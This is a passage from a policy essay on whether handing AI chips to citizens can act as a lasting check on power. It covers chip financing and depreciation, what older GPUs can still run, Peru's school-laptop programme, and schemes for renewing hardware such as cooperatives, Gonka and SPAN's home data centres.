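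The largest companies borrow against their whole business. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Rating agencies consider default on these bonds unlikely, which keeps the interest low. With an ordinary bond, the borrower pays only interest until the bond matures, and if one batch of chips earns less than expected, the company can repay the debt with money from the rest of its business.

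A small cloud company borrows against its chips and its customers' rental contracts. Zeoli says that such loans run for three to five years and that the borrower must repay them before the customer's contract ends. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* notes that IREN, a former Bitcoin miner, gets some of its financing through 36-month leases. Lenders evidently don't want repayment to depend on what a chip earns in its sixth year.

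The newsletter writer kaigolden says in *How to Invest in GPUs* that small investors can borrow 70 per cent of the hardware's value at an interest rate in the "mid-teens". The newsletter promotes this kind of investment and advertises returns above 30 per cent. If investors put up the other 30 per cent, earn a 30 per cent return on it and pay 15 per cent interest on the loan, the hardware earns 19.5 per cent of its value, more than half of which goes to the lender.

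The late buyer who pays $27,000 and borrows $18,900 of it at 15 per cent for three years owes about $8,300 a year. The chip clears $12,000, $9,100 and $6,800 in those years, so the buyer has to find $1,500 in the third year and may have spent the first year's surplus by then. If the chip were idle 50 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent, the rent would fall short of the loan payment from the second year. A large company that sold a bond at, say, 5 per cent would pay $945 a year in interest on the same sum.

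An individual with no customer contract has even less to offer a lender, and would usually have to borrow on personal credit or pledge a home. Taxes add to the individual's disadvantage, because companies can deduct a chip's depreciation from their taxable profits. The deduction is worth more the earlier it comes, as ornncompute notes, and Kaigolden cites an American rule that lets investors deduct the whole cost at once. Someone with little taxable income gains almost nothing from such deductions.

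### Why poorer owners spend the rent or sell

People with little money have good reasons to put a high value on having money now. They may be behind on the rent for their home, or have credit card debt with a higher interest rate than any chip will earn. This means a higher r in the pricing equation.

An owner who discounts future income at 30 per cent a year would value the late buyer's income at about $20,800, while a company that discounts it at 8 per cent would value it at $31,600. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, so chips will tend to move from people with high discount rates to companies with lower ones, even if nobody is foolish or under pressure to sell. The household in the table has an even stronger reason to sell. Its chip would earn $9,900 in six years at home, and Cao and colleagues' price for a used H100 was nearly twice that.

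Owners who keep their chips face a milder version of the same problem. The rent is highest in the first two years, when the chip is working well and its replacement seems a long way off. They also have to save for a chip whose price and earnings nobody can predict.

The political benefit of distributed ownership doesn't change the calculation for any one owner. If ten million citizens hold a tenth of a country's compute, one person who sells weakens the check on power by a ten-millionth and keeps the whole sale price. Each owner can therefore sensibly sell, even while hoping that the others won't. A pooled fund that nobody can cash in would avoid this problem, and it could probably borrow more cheaply than its members.

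## What an old chip can still do

An owner who keeps a chip can do more with it each year, because developers keep improving the models that run on it. This is the best reply to the objection that chips lose their value as they age. If models improve quickly enough, a chip handed out once may be more useful to its owner in its fifth year than in its first.

### Better models on the same hardware

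In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) reports that his RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020 that once ran Llama 2, now runs Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. He considers it better than the largest Llama 3 model, which is fifteen times the size and about 21 months older. He used to need eight of these cards to load one copy of the largest Llama 2 model, and the same eight can now run about 15 AI agents at once. Osman doesn't say how he compared the models, and his company sells software for running AI on customers' own hardware.

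As developers find better training data and methods, models can do the same job with fewer parameters. A smaller model fits in an old chip's memory, and the chip usually has less to read and calculate for each piece of text.

Osman cites a study in Nature Machine Intelligence that tested 51 open models on five benchmarks. Its results imply that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. In his own example, the number halved every 5.4 months. The study's pace cannot last for the life of a chip. After five years, a model with about 5 million parameters, roughly the data in one phone photo, would match GLM 5.2, a leading open-weight model with 744 billion.

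The trend is more believable over a shorter period. Osman predicts that by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2. At four bits per parameter, such a card can hold about 50 billion parameters with some working memory left, so a model that capable would have to become 15 times smaller. That would take 14 months at the study's pace and 21 months at the pace of Osman's example.

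In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one high-end gaming GPU, which then cost less than $2,500, matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The leading models of about 30 billion parameters scored 36 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in mid-2024 and 74 per cent a year later. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

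### How far behind the open models are

Owners with more memory can run larger open-weight models. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so the gap doesn't seem to be closing. The lag also varies by skill. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about seven months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly and six to seven months for attacking and defending computer systems.

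When progress is fast, a short lag in time can mean a large gap in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM 5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Still, open models have become good enough for paid work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

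The four-month figure applies only to people who can run the biggest open models. At four bits per parameter, GLM 5.2 takes up about 370 gigabytes, most of the memory of five 80-gigabyte A100s. A household with one chip is closer to the 6-to-12-month lag, and a village that pools its chips could do better.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Researchers agree that reaching a given level of AI ability takes less money or computation each year, but their estimates of how much less vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares the cost of running models on the same benchmarks at different dates. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own AI, looks at the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

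| What falls, for the same ability | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Parameters (study cited by Osman) | 11 |
| Parameters (Osman's own example) | 4.7 |
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | 6 |
| Compute, from better algorithms alone (*Sovereign by necessity?*) | 2.8 |
| Price of running a model (*The Price of Progress*) | 5–10 |
| Price per token, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | more than 3 |

Someone with an old chip gets only part of these gains. Prices fall partly because new chips are more efficient and sellers compete harder, but neither makes an A100 faster. Cheaper training doesn't directly help an owner who runs models that others have trained. The fall in parameter counts helps most. However, *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the improvement on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so those results may remain out of reach for a slow chip.

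### A cluster of discarded chips

Cao and colleagues ran their cluster of 128 used V100s for a year to test how much an old chip can do. Their most demanding model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at its normal precision, while each V100 has 16 gigabytes.

Cao and colleagues solved the memory problem by dividing the model's 80 layers among the chips. Each chip does the calculations for one or more layers, then passes a small result to the next chip. Serving software usually splits each layer across several chips instead, but this requires fast links, and the V100's links are a third as fast as the H100's. The team wrote its own program, in which the servers' CPUs pass the results along while the GPUs keep calculating.

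The table compares the cluster with newer machines running the same model. A token is the small piece of text a model handles at each step, usually a word or part of one.

| Tokens per second | 128 V100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s | 8 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, short answer | 1,512 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| Short prompt, long answer | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 |
| Recorded chats | 3,520 | 3,402 | 5,265 | 41,857 |

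Eight B200s were 10 to 25 times as fast as the V100 cluster, whose performance Cao and colleagues call competitive. The B200 system cost $600,000 and the cluster $22,000, so the V100s produced 1.1 to 2.8 times as much per dollar of purchase price as the B200s. For the long prompts, where this advantage is smallest, Cao and colleagues claim a factor of 3.2 because they count only the price of the V100s and leave out the servers. The A100 and H100 figures come from older serving software, which probably makes those chips look slower than they are.

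A group of citizens wouldn't need 128 chips. In every test, the 128-chip cluster's reported speed is exactly eight times that of a 16-chip group, so the cluster seems to be eight copies of that group. Sixteen V100s cost $960 without their servers and produce 317 tokens a second when generating long answers. That is enough for about 50 people to read at once, although the paper does not report how long each would wait.

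Electricity is the main drawback. The V100s used 16 to 41 times as much per token as the B200s. At a household price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens still cost only 22 to 51 cents, less than the 88 cents one company charges for a million tokens from a similar model. But the paper's energy figures imply that each V100 drew only about 60 watts, a fifth of its rated power, which seems low for a busy chip. At full power, the electricity would cost $1.10 to $2.50, and buying from the company would be cheaper.

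The experiment also provides some of the missing evidence on how often older chips fail. In a year, one of the 128 V100s broke, along with five ordinary processors and two network cards. Restarts and resets fixed the other 50 problems. The V100s' annual failure rate was therefore 0.8 per cent, about the same as for Delta's new H100s, although with a single case the true rate could be as high as 4 per cent. The team had stress-tested the chips beforehand and removed the unsuitable ones.

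### Lighter work for older chips

Large companies already give their older chips less demanding work. The six-year sequence described earlier, from training to answering users to jobs that can wait, is an analysts' framework, not a record of where particular chips went. But according to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, cloud companies did something similar with ordinary servers, and lengthened the servers' accounting lives from three or four years to six after finding enough customers for old machines. For AI chips, theCUBE Research expects five years to become normal because Nvidia releases new designs so quickly.

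Chips spread among households would not be used for training, so they would lose nothing when they became too slow for it. From the start, they would do the work that companies give to older chips. Jobs that can wait would suit them best, because a customer who needs the results by morning doesn't mind if one household switches its machine off.

### Uses that need a certain amount of compute

Whether an old chip is good enough depends on what distributed ownership is supposed to do as a check on power. Five years after its purchase in late 2021, an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold a compressed version of Qwen 3.6 and a fairly long document.

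An old chip that can run a small model is enough for a private assistant. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models can already handle most of what people want from a personal agent, such as scheduling, summarising and operating other programs. It cites a model with 4 billion parameters that was about as good at finding information as one 170 times its size. It also acknowledges that small models remain well behind larger ones in open-ended science, programming from vague instructions and tasks that need deep knowledge.

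Replacement hardware for this purpose is also cheap. According to *OpenJarvis* (2026), which compares AI models on personal devices, a $599 graphics card or a $999 Mac Mini could run models with 8 or 9 billion parameters in April 2026. A $1,999 machine could run some models with around 120 billion. A family that wants only a private assistant may therefore never need to buy another data-centre chip.

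Independent communication and analysis need somewhat more compute, but the amount doesn't have to grow with the world's total. A newspaper with a few five-year-old A100s can translate documents, transcribe interviews and search leaked files, and nobody can switch its model off remotely. Gretzinger argues in *The Chip, Not the Code* that this is the part of the case for decentralised AI that holds without reservation, because a trained model is a file and many people in different countries can keep copies.

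Some of this work depends on what the other side has. A citizen suing the government needs better legal advice if the government's lawyers have better AI, and a newspaper has to defend itself against hackers who use the latest models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A government can easily afford that. The newspaper's old A100 would still help it write articles, but might not help it find a security flaw before an attacker uses it.

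A chip needs customers to earn income. Rental prices show that the A100 still has them, so a five-year-old holding can earn income for now. Better software has mixed effects on those earnings. If improved models let the chip produce three times as many answers of a given quality each year, but the price of such answers falls fivefold, the owner's revenue from them drops by 40 per cent. The owner can make up for this by using a better model to sell better answers, as long as that model fits in the chip's memory.

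### Uses that depend on the share

Better software doesn't restore the citizens' bargaining power. If a new model doubles what every chip can do, the citizens' share of total capacity stays the same. The ruler's suppliers also keep adding chips, and at the recent pace of growth, a tenth share of the world's compute falls to about a thousandth in five years, far too little for a strike.

If the ruler has closed models and the citizens have open ones, the citizens' effective share of compute is smaller from the start. If the compute needed for a given task falls fivefold each year, a ruler whose models are four months ahead gets about 1.7 times as much work from each chip. Citizens with a tenth of the chips can then do only about 6 per cent of the work.

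A strike by owners of old chips could still hurt if the chips ran something the government couldn't quickly move elsewhere, such as a region's hospital records system. But this leverage would last only until the government had made a backup.

It is less clear whether old chips can deter a government. A few nuclear weapons can deter a country that has thousands, because a few are enough to destroy its cities. If a small group of citizens could cause that kind of damage through computer attacks, the size of their holding would matter little. But a government with more compute and better models can look for the same weaknesses first and fix them. By Epoch's figures, open models were half a year behind the best closed models at such attacks. Five-year-old chips are unlikely to deter a government that uses this lead, though they may deter a careless one.

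Citizens also can't match a rival's research with old chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a budget that covers one frontier training run today will cover about a five-hundredth of one in five years. The main obstacle for chips in people's homes is the lack of fast links between them, which would have ruled out this kind of training even when the chips were new. Their owners can still adapt existing open models to their own needs.

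### What could stop the improvement

An old chip can do more over time only if developers keep publishing better models, and those developers need large data centres of their own. Osman thinks businesses will have to pay for this by moving money from cloud subscriptions to their own hardware, which would give developers a reason to keep releasing open models. Developers are still free to keep their models closed. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, as available only through the company's service.

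If the releases stopped, existing models would keep working, so the A100 would be as useful as before in absolute terms, but everyone with access to the closed models would move further ahead. The reply to the objection would then be much weaker, since without better models to run, the chip would no longer become more useful with age.

New open models may also become harder to run on old chips. Some of the recent savings come from a four-bit number format that only Nvidia's Blackwell and later chips can process at full speed. Agents that work through long documents need memory for the text as well as the model, so a card that can hold the model may not have room for both. The best open models also tend to be large. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), which tested how well models turn text into cause-and-effect diagrams, local models matched mid-range cloud services, but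 the strongest local models needed desktop computers with 192 to 512 gigabytes of memory.

### How long the check has to last

Citizens might want a check on power only for a short transition, for example while a country decides who may command its AI systems and writes the rules into law. A holding that decays in four years could be enough for that. If they need some minimum share m to have any leverage, a starting share s₀ will last for

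T = ln(s₀/m) / ln G

years, where G is again the yearly growth factor of the world's compute. With a starting share of 10 per cent, a minimum of 1 per cent and growth of 2.5 times a year, the leverage lasts two and a half years. To make it last four, the citizens would have to start with 39 per cent. Nobody knows what the minimum is, and it may be well above 1 per cent.

For uses that need only a fixed amount of compute, the check lasts as long as the chip works and has suitable software. An A100 could serve a newspaper until around 2030, ten years after its release. That would comfortably cover a four-year transition, but a permanent settlement needs a check that still works for people not yet born, and no chip will last that long.

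Even if the transition is short, citizens need their leverage when machines become able to replace soldiers and clerks, and nobody knows when that will be. If the government hands out chips in 2027 and the transition begins in 2035, a holding that lasts four years will be useless for bargaining. Companies are also likely to buy hardware especially fast during the transition, so the citizens' share could shrink fastest just when they need it.

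A ruler who can predict when the citizens' leverage will run out may wait until then, or may agree to limits and break them later. The citizens would have to use their temporary leverage to win something more lasting, such as a legal right to new hardware or control over the companies that buy it. They would need to act early, since their share of compute is largest on the day the chips arrive.

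## What happened to equipment that was handed out once

A government that has given out hardware might keep replacing it even if no law requires it to. The best-documented test is Peru's programme, which began giving laptops to schoolchildren in 2008. Researchers followed some of the schools for ten years, continuing long after the officials who started the programme had left.

### The first fifteen months

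The laptops came from One Laptop per Child, a project that grew out of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2005 it announced a $100 laptop for poor countries, but governments ended up paying about $200. The machine, called the XO, was sturdy, used little power and ran a version of Linux. Estimates of how many Peru bought range from 800,000 to a million. Its government bought more than any other country's and spent over $200 million, according to *Ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (Bajak, 2012).

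In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) studied 319 small rural schools, of which 209 were randomly assigned to receive laptops and 110 to a comparison group. After about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the comparison schools had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82 per cent of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, against 26 per cent in the comparison schools. Pupils in the laptop schools scored no better in maths and language. They were ahead by about five months of normal progress on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed, but this difference was only marginally statistically significant.

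In those 15 months, 13 per cent of the children's laptops malfunctioned, and about half of these were never successfully repaired. Another 0.3 per cent were stolen. The unrepaired and stolen laptops amount to a loss of about 5.5 per cent a year, roughly seven times the rate at which Cao and colleagues' data-centre cluster of used V100s lost chips.

Fear of damage kept far more laptops from being used at home than actual damage did. National policy allowed pupils to take the machines home, but the ministry would not replace any that were badly damaged or stolen, so some head teachers kept them at school. Some parents preferred not to have a laptop in the house because they wrongly believed they would have to pay if it broke. Only about 40 per cent of pupils had taken theirs home in the week before the survey.

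### School records up to 2019

*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) followed a separate group of 531 rural schools, 296 of which were randomly selected to receive laptops in 2009. In most years up to 2019, the selected schools reported at least one XO per pupil. But they lost more than two-fifths of their pupils over the same decade, so a steady ratio means far fewer laptops and doesn't show that broken ones were replaced.

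| | XOs per pupil, selected schools | XOs per pupil, comparison schools | Pupils per selected school | Implied XOs per selected school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 59 | 67 |
| 2013 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 45 | 51 |
| 2016 | 1.11 | 0.34 | 38 | 42 |
| 2019 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 35 | 36 |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies two averages. It suggests that nearly half the laptops had disappeared from the records in nine years. At the first study's loss rate of 5.5 per cent a year, 40 of the 67 would have remained, so ordinary breakage could explain most of the decline. Schools may also have passed spare machines to other schools, and new deliveries may have hidden some of the losses.

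The table also shows a small case of dilution. The selected schools had about as many laptops per pupil in 2019 as in 2010, but they went from having more than forty times as many per pupil as the comparison schools to a little over twice as many, because the government had started giving laptops to the comparison schools too.

Head teachers supplied most of these figures, which count laptops whether or not they work. A survey from November 2013 suggests that many did not work, or at least were not being used. That year the selected schools were recorded as having 1.12 laptops per pupil, but only 74 per cent of the fifth- and sixth-graders surveyed said they had one of their own at school. Teachers had some of the others, though too few to explain the gap. The rest were presumably broken or in storage. Jeff Patzer, an engineer who maintained the laptops in the Peruvian highlands in 2010,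 wrote in a blog post quoted by Bajak that people who didn't know how to update the faulty software boxed up their laptops. Some pupils kept using damaged ones. WFAE (2012) quoted a child whose laptop screen was half black.

Better computers never replaced the old laptops either. The XO went into mass production in 2007, and in 2019 it still made up about four-fifths of the computers recorded in the selected schools.

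Cueto and colleagues found no improvement in school results over the decade. Their 2024 paper reported that slightly fewer pupils finished primary school on time, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The later version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect on finishing primary or secondary school. The pupils became much better at using the XO, but no better at using the internet, which hardly any of their schools had.

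### Who was supposed to repair them

Nobody had clearly been made responsible for maintaining the equipment. Tarazona Ramos's *Aplicando las tecnologías de información y comunicación (TIC)*, a summary published by Peru's education ministry, describes an official evaluation that found no procedure for maintenance. The national technology office, the regional and local education offices and the schools could each assume that someone else was responsible for a broken laptop. The programme spent more than 85 per cent of its budget every year and always gave priority to buying equipment. Another evaluation in the same summary found that use was declining, partly because of a lack of technical support.

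In Cueto and colleagues' 2013 survey, about 12 per cent of teachers in the selected schools said that a technician had come to repair or maintain computers in the previous five years. In the comparison schools, which had far fewer laptops, about 4 per cent said so.

By 2012 a new official, Sandro Marcone, was running the programme. He told Bajak that the ministry would replace 41,000 laptops that had burned in a warehouse fire, and would also replace broken ones, a more generous policy than the original. But it would no longer make multimillion-dollar purchases and "distribute (computers) like candy". Peru eventually renewed the equipment, though it took an emergency. The next mass distribution, of about a million tablets, came during the COVID-19 pandemic, more than a decade after the first laptops.

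Regular replacement would have been affordable, though a serious expense for a poor country's schools. A $200 laptop replaced every five years costs $40 a year, or about 9 per cent of what Peru spent on each primary pupil in 2009. For 900,000 laptops, that comes to $36 million a year, before repairs and training. The original purchase had to be approved only once, but replacement would have had to compete with teachers' pay in every year's budget.

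### Public machines with planned renewal

Public computing centres show what happens when replacement is planned. IDRIS, a computing centre of the French national research organisation CNRS, runs Jean Zay, a supercomputer that researchers share. By 2024 the supercomputer had received its fourth extension, which added 1,456 H100 GPUs.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that IDRIS keeps its GPUs busy 85 to 94 per cent of the time for five to six years, then gives them lighter work for several more. This is further evidence against the claim that a busy GPU fails within three years, although the paper gives no failure rates and the H100s are too new to have been through the full cycle.

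The study, which is about environmental impact, spreads the emissions from making the equipment over assumed lifetimes of 10 years for the computers, 20 for the cooling system and 25 for the power supply. The building is more than 50 years old. An institution that already has the building, power and cooling can install several generations of chips, which a household receiving a single machine can't do.

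Pooling also makes the hardware more useful. Training Lucie 7B, an open-source French language model, took 574,564 H100-hours over about three months. That was roughly 5 per cent of what the new extension supplies in a year. A single H100 would have needed 66 years, even if it could have held the whole model and its training data. People can run the finished model on their own hardware, so a shared public machine can supply part of what owners of old chips depend on.

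But planned renewal has not preserved Jean Zay's share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the 1,456 H100s were about one in 4,600 of the world's H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and one in 13,700 a year later. France would have had to triple the extension within that year to maintain its share. Renewal gives the centre enough capacity for research, but the big companies are expanding theirs much faster.

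The United States took a different approach with the pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combined federal supercomputers with contributions from 26 companies and non-profit organisations. These included cloud credits and other resources from Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, estimate that the pilot offered the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, which they consider too little even for American researchers. That amount is one four-thousandth of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

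Cloud credits don't age as chips do, but a donor can decide to give less next year. Researchers can tolerate that risk better than people who want compute as protection against the donor.

The European Union has gone further towards paying for renewal. EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, has a budget of about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, so it can buy machines over several years. Nagar and Eaves report plans for nine new supercomputers, which would triple the programme's AI capacity. But about a billion euros a year is far less than the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026, and the funding ends in 2027 unless governments agree on a new budget.

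The users of these machines own none of the hardware. They apply for time, and the operator can turn them down. A government that controls the operator could therefore cut off its opponents quickly, even if it had kept renewing the chips for decades.

### What carries over to AI chips

Peru's neglected school laptops are a poor guide to what happens to chips that customers want to rent, because the laptops earned no income. When one broke, somebody had to pay for the repair, and nobody lost money by putting it off. In the earlier calculation, the late buyer's H100 earns $12,000 in its first year after running costs, so an owner with the same earnings loses about $1,000 for every month the chip is broken. A professional operator will get it fixed, and the owner can pay for the repair out of the rent.

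They are a better guide to a chip that a family or a village newspaper keeps for its own use. Such a chip may be very useful, but it brings in no money for repairs, and there may be nobody nearby who can do them. This is a problem for the case for distributed ownership, because independent use is the purpose least affected by dilution but also the one where the hardware depends most on the owner's own money and skill, or on a public repair service.

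Better versions of the XO's software existed, but many teachers didn't know how to install them. An old AI chip likewise becomes more useful only if somebody downloads the new models and gets them to run. In 2026 most recipients would have an internet connection and could ask an AI model for help, so updating the software should be easier than it was in the Andes in 2010. Budgeting for technicians would still be wise, since few people have ever administered a server.

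Recipients would probably be more afraid of damaging chips. Peruvian families worried about a $200 laptop, and a used H100 costs $18,500 without its server. Recipients who thought they would have to pay that much for any damage might leave the machine in its box, or hand it to a professional operator and lose physical control of it. A programme could prevent much of this by stating clearly at the start who bears the loss, which would have cost Peru's ministry very little.

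The Peruvian records also show how a register can overstate the compute that citizens hold. A government could truthfully report that it had distributed a tenth of the country's chips, and that most were still on the register, even if many of them were broken or unplugged. An inspector would have to test a sample to find out. Losing half the machines over nine years, though, would weaken citizens' bargaining power no more than nine months of growth in the world's compute at 2.5 times a year.

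A chip's rent pays for its repairs, but it also gives the chip resale value. Some Peruvian parents tried to sell even the laptops their children received, according to Oscar Becerra, who ran the programme until 2011. He said the parents mistakenly believed they owned the machines. The mistake was understandable, because One Laptop per Child's first principle was that the children should own them.

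If chips sell for nearly a hundred times as much, many more people will try to sell them, for the reasons given earlier about poorer owners. Ownership could then become concentrated again within a year or two, while every chip still worked perfectly. Peru's ministry could tell parents that the laptops were not theirs to sell. A programme meant to make citizens the owners of their chips can't say that as easily, unless the citizens own the chips jointly or accept a limit on sales from the start.

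## Arrangements that keep replacing the hardware, and who can stop them

A limit on sales would keep chips with the citizens who received them, but it would not replace any. Someone has to buy new chips every few years, and the buyer can usually stop. A government that stops replacing chips whose owners are supposed to restrain it not only saves some money, as it would by no longer replacing school laptops, but also frees itself from that restraint.

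### Owners who must save part of the rent

The simplest arrangement is a law that makes each owner put part of a chip's rent into an account reserved for new hardware. The operator who rents out the chip could deduct the money before paying the owner, as employers do with income tax. The owner pays the full cost, buys a replacement when the old chip stops being worth running, and keeps the same control over the machine.

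By the earlier figures, a late buyer of an H100 could replace its capacity after six years by saving 15 per cent of what the chip earns, while a household would have to save 57 per cent. A single savings rate would therefore suit both poorly. At 15 per cent, the household would save only about $1,500 towards a $5,600 replacement. A family that uses its chip itself would have no rental income to save. No savings rate would be high enough to maintain an owner's share of compute if total compute kept growing at recent rates.

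Requiring owners to save helps because they tend to put it off. Florida used to let condominium owners vote to skip saving for structural repairs, and many did. The state ended that option for buildings of three or more storeys after one in Surfside collapsed in 2021, killing 98 people.

Governments can also easily drain compulsory savings. Argentina's government took over the country's private pension accounts in 2008. Chile's Congress took a more popular approach in 2020 and 2021, letting people withdraw part of their pension savings three times, and they took out about $50 billion. A ruler who wanted to weaken chip owners could similarly let them withdraw their savings for replacement chips. Owners would keep their current chips and most would welcome the money, but few could afford replacements later.

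### Cooperatives

A cooperative can save for its members. It owns the chips, rents them out, keeps enough of the rent to buy replacements and shares out the rest. Members usually have one vote each, however much they put in. Because the cooperative buys many chips at once, it can use one member's savings even if they would pay for only a fifth of a chip.

A chip cooperative's own members are the people most likely to end it. In 1997 the members of Halifax, Britain's largest building society, voted to turn it into an ordinary company in return for free shares worth well over £1,000 per member. Members of a chip cooperative would face the same temptation whenever the price of used chips jumped, as it did in 2026. Italian law reduces the temptation. Cooperatives must put at least 30 per cent of each year's surplus into a reserve, and those that deal mainly with their own members may never distribute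 that reserve to them, even if the cooperative closes.

A government could still tax the cooperative, seize its building or refuse it a power connection. A few hundred chips in one place are easier to take than a few hundred in separate homes.

### Gonka

Gonka is a network of independently owned GPUs with no central building. *We watched social media concentrate* (Liberman and Liberman, 2026), written by Gonka's founders, describes the network as designed for running AI models. Each owner, called a host, keeps the machine and runs the network's software on it. According to Gonka, the machine runs a short calculation about once a day, and the result sets its weight for the next day. The weight determines how many customer requests the host receives and how many of the network's coins it earns.

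Gonka's hosts pay for their own hardware, and the network doesn't replace it. Hosts who buy nothing new fall behind quickly, because Gonka divides a fixed quantity of new coins among all hosts by weight and halves that quantity about every four years. If the network's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, a host who added nothing would earn about a third as many coins each year as the year before. To make up for that, the coin's price would have to triple every year, or fees from customers would have to rise.

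The host's voting power shrinks too. Gonka gives votes only to hosts, in proportion to their compute, so people who only own coins can't buy influence directly. But Gonka counts only 20 per cent of a host's voting weight automatically, and the host has to lock up coins as collateral to use the rest. A citizen who received a chip but had no coins would therefore have a fifth of the votes of a neighbour with the same chip and full collateral.

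The collateral rule also makes a takeover harder. If all existing hosts had locked up enough coins, a company that joined without any would need more than five times their combined compute to outvote them, though it could buy coins.

Small owners also have to meet hardware requirements. Spheron's host guide, *Gonka AI Node*, specifies at least 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, and two or more machines with eight H200s each for the largest models. According to Coinlive, the Gonka team says that owners of a single card can take part through pools. The founders told Adebayo, in *Who Owns The Future Of Compute?*, that they had left out delegation, in which one participant votes for another, because it had concentrated power in other networks. But if a pool registers as one host, its manager may have much the same power as a delegate.

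The hosts control a communal fund of 120 million coins, and they could vote to spend it on chips for members who can't afford them. DEX Screener's *Wrapped Gonka*, a market listing, showed a tradable version of the coin priced at about 16 cents. At that price the fund would be worth about $19 million, or roughly a thousand used H100s. But the listing also showed only $743,000 of money and coins available for trading, so the hosts could not sell anywhere near 120 million coins at that price. Because votes are weighted by compute, the owners with the most chips would decide whether to spend the fund this way.

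No single company can switch Gonka off, which is its main advantage as a check on power. A government could ban it or block its traffic, but to reach the machines it would have to deal with each host separately.

### Data centres in people's homes

SPAN, a San Francisco maker of electrical panels, plans to put small AI data centres outside houses, in a system it calls XFRA. Most American homes use far less electricity than their connection can carry, and SPAN's panel tracks the spare capacity so the computers can use it. According to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*, each unit has 16 Nvidia GPUs and draws about 12.5 kilowatts. The company planned a trial in 100 new homes in the south-western United States for autumn 2026. From 2027 it hopes to add more than a gigawatt a year, which would take about 80,000 homes. Corbit (2026), in *Sunrun and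 SPAN Bring AI Compute Infrastructure to New Home Communities*, reports that Sunrun, which installs home solar panels and batteries, has joined the effort.

SPAN will own the chips and the battery at each home, according to Latitude Media, so the compute would be spread across many homes but owned by one company. The household provides a wall, a connection and a patch of garden, and SPAN sells the computing power to cloud and AI companies. Arch Rao, SPAN's founder, compares the arrangement to rooftop solar panels owned by someone other than the homeowner.

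The accounts of what the household pays and receives don't quite match. Latitude Media reports that installation is free and that the household pays $150 a month for electricity and internet, less than it would normally spend. Rao and Lander write in *XFRA™ White Paper* that SPAN pays the household a monthly rental to subsidise those bills. SPAN's help page, *What is XFRA*, includes the system in the price of the new home and warns that the terms are not final. Buyers might therefore help pay for a machine that SPAN owns. Residents may not own the house either, since the white paper describes SPAN's trial partner as a company that builds homes for rent.

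SPAN decides when to replace the chips. The white paper describes modules that SPAN can add one at a time but gives no replacement schedule. SPAN has good reason to replace the chips promptly, because each home's spare power is limited, but doing so may be expensive. Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that repairs and moving work around could cost more than SPAN expects.

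Having the machine in the garden gives the household little leverage. SPAN's software assigns all the work and can cut off a unit that someone removes. If a home loses power, the software moves the job to another home, and it could presumably do the same if a resident unplugged the machine in protest. It would struggle only if a large part of the network unplugged together. But a ruler could gain control of every machine with one order to SPAN.

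A household would find it hard to own the unit instead. An investor in SPAN estimated that each home might host about $1 million of equipment, according to pv magazine's *Span and Nvidia to develop AI data centers in your backyard* (2026). That is too high for these units, because it uses a cost per gigawatt from big data centres and assumes 19.2 kilowatts per home. At 12.5 kilowatts, the same method gives $625,000. Rao's figure of $3 million per megawatt comes to $37,500 per home, or about $2,300 per GPU, so it presumably excludes the chips. Even a household that received the unit free would struggle to pay for the electricity. Running it nonstop uses about 9,100 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs nearly $1,400 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

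SPAN's system would suit distributed ownership better if citizens held title to the units and could direct them to another operator. The physical network would stay the same, but the owners would need a contract that let them change the software and credentials, because control of these gives control of the chips.

### A levy on new chips

A government could instead require chip makers or large buyers to hand over a fixed fraction of all new chips every year to citizens, local associations or trustees.

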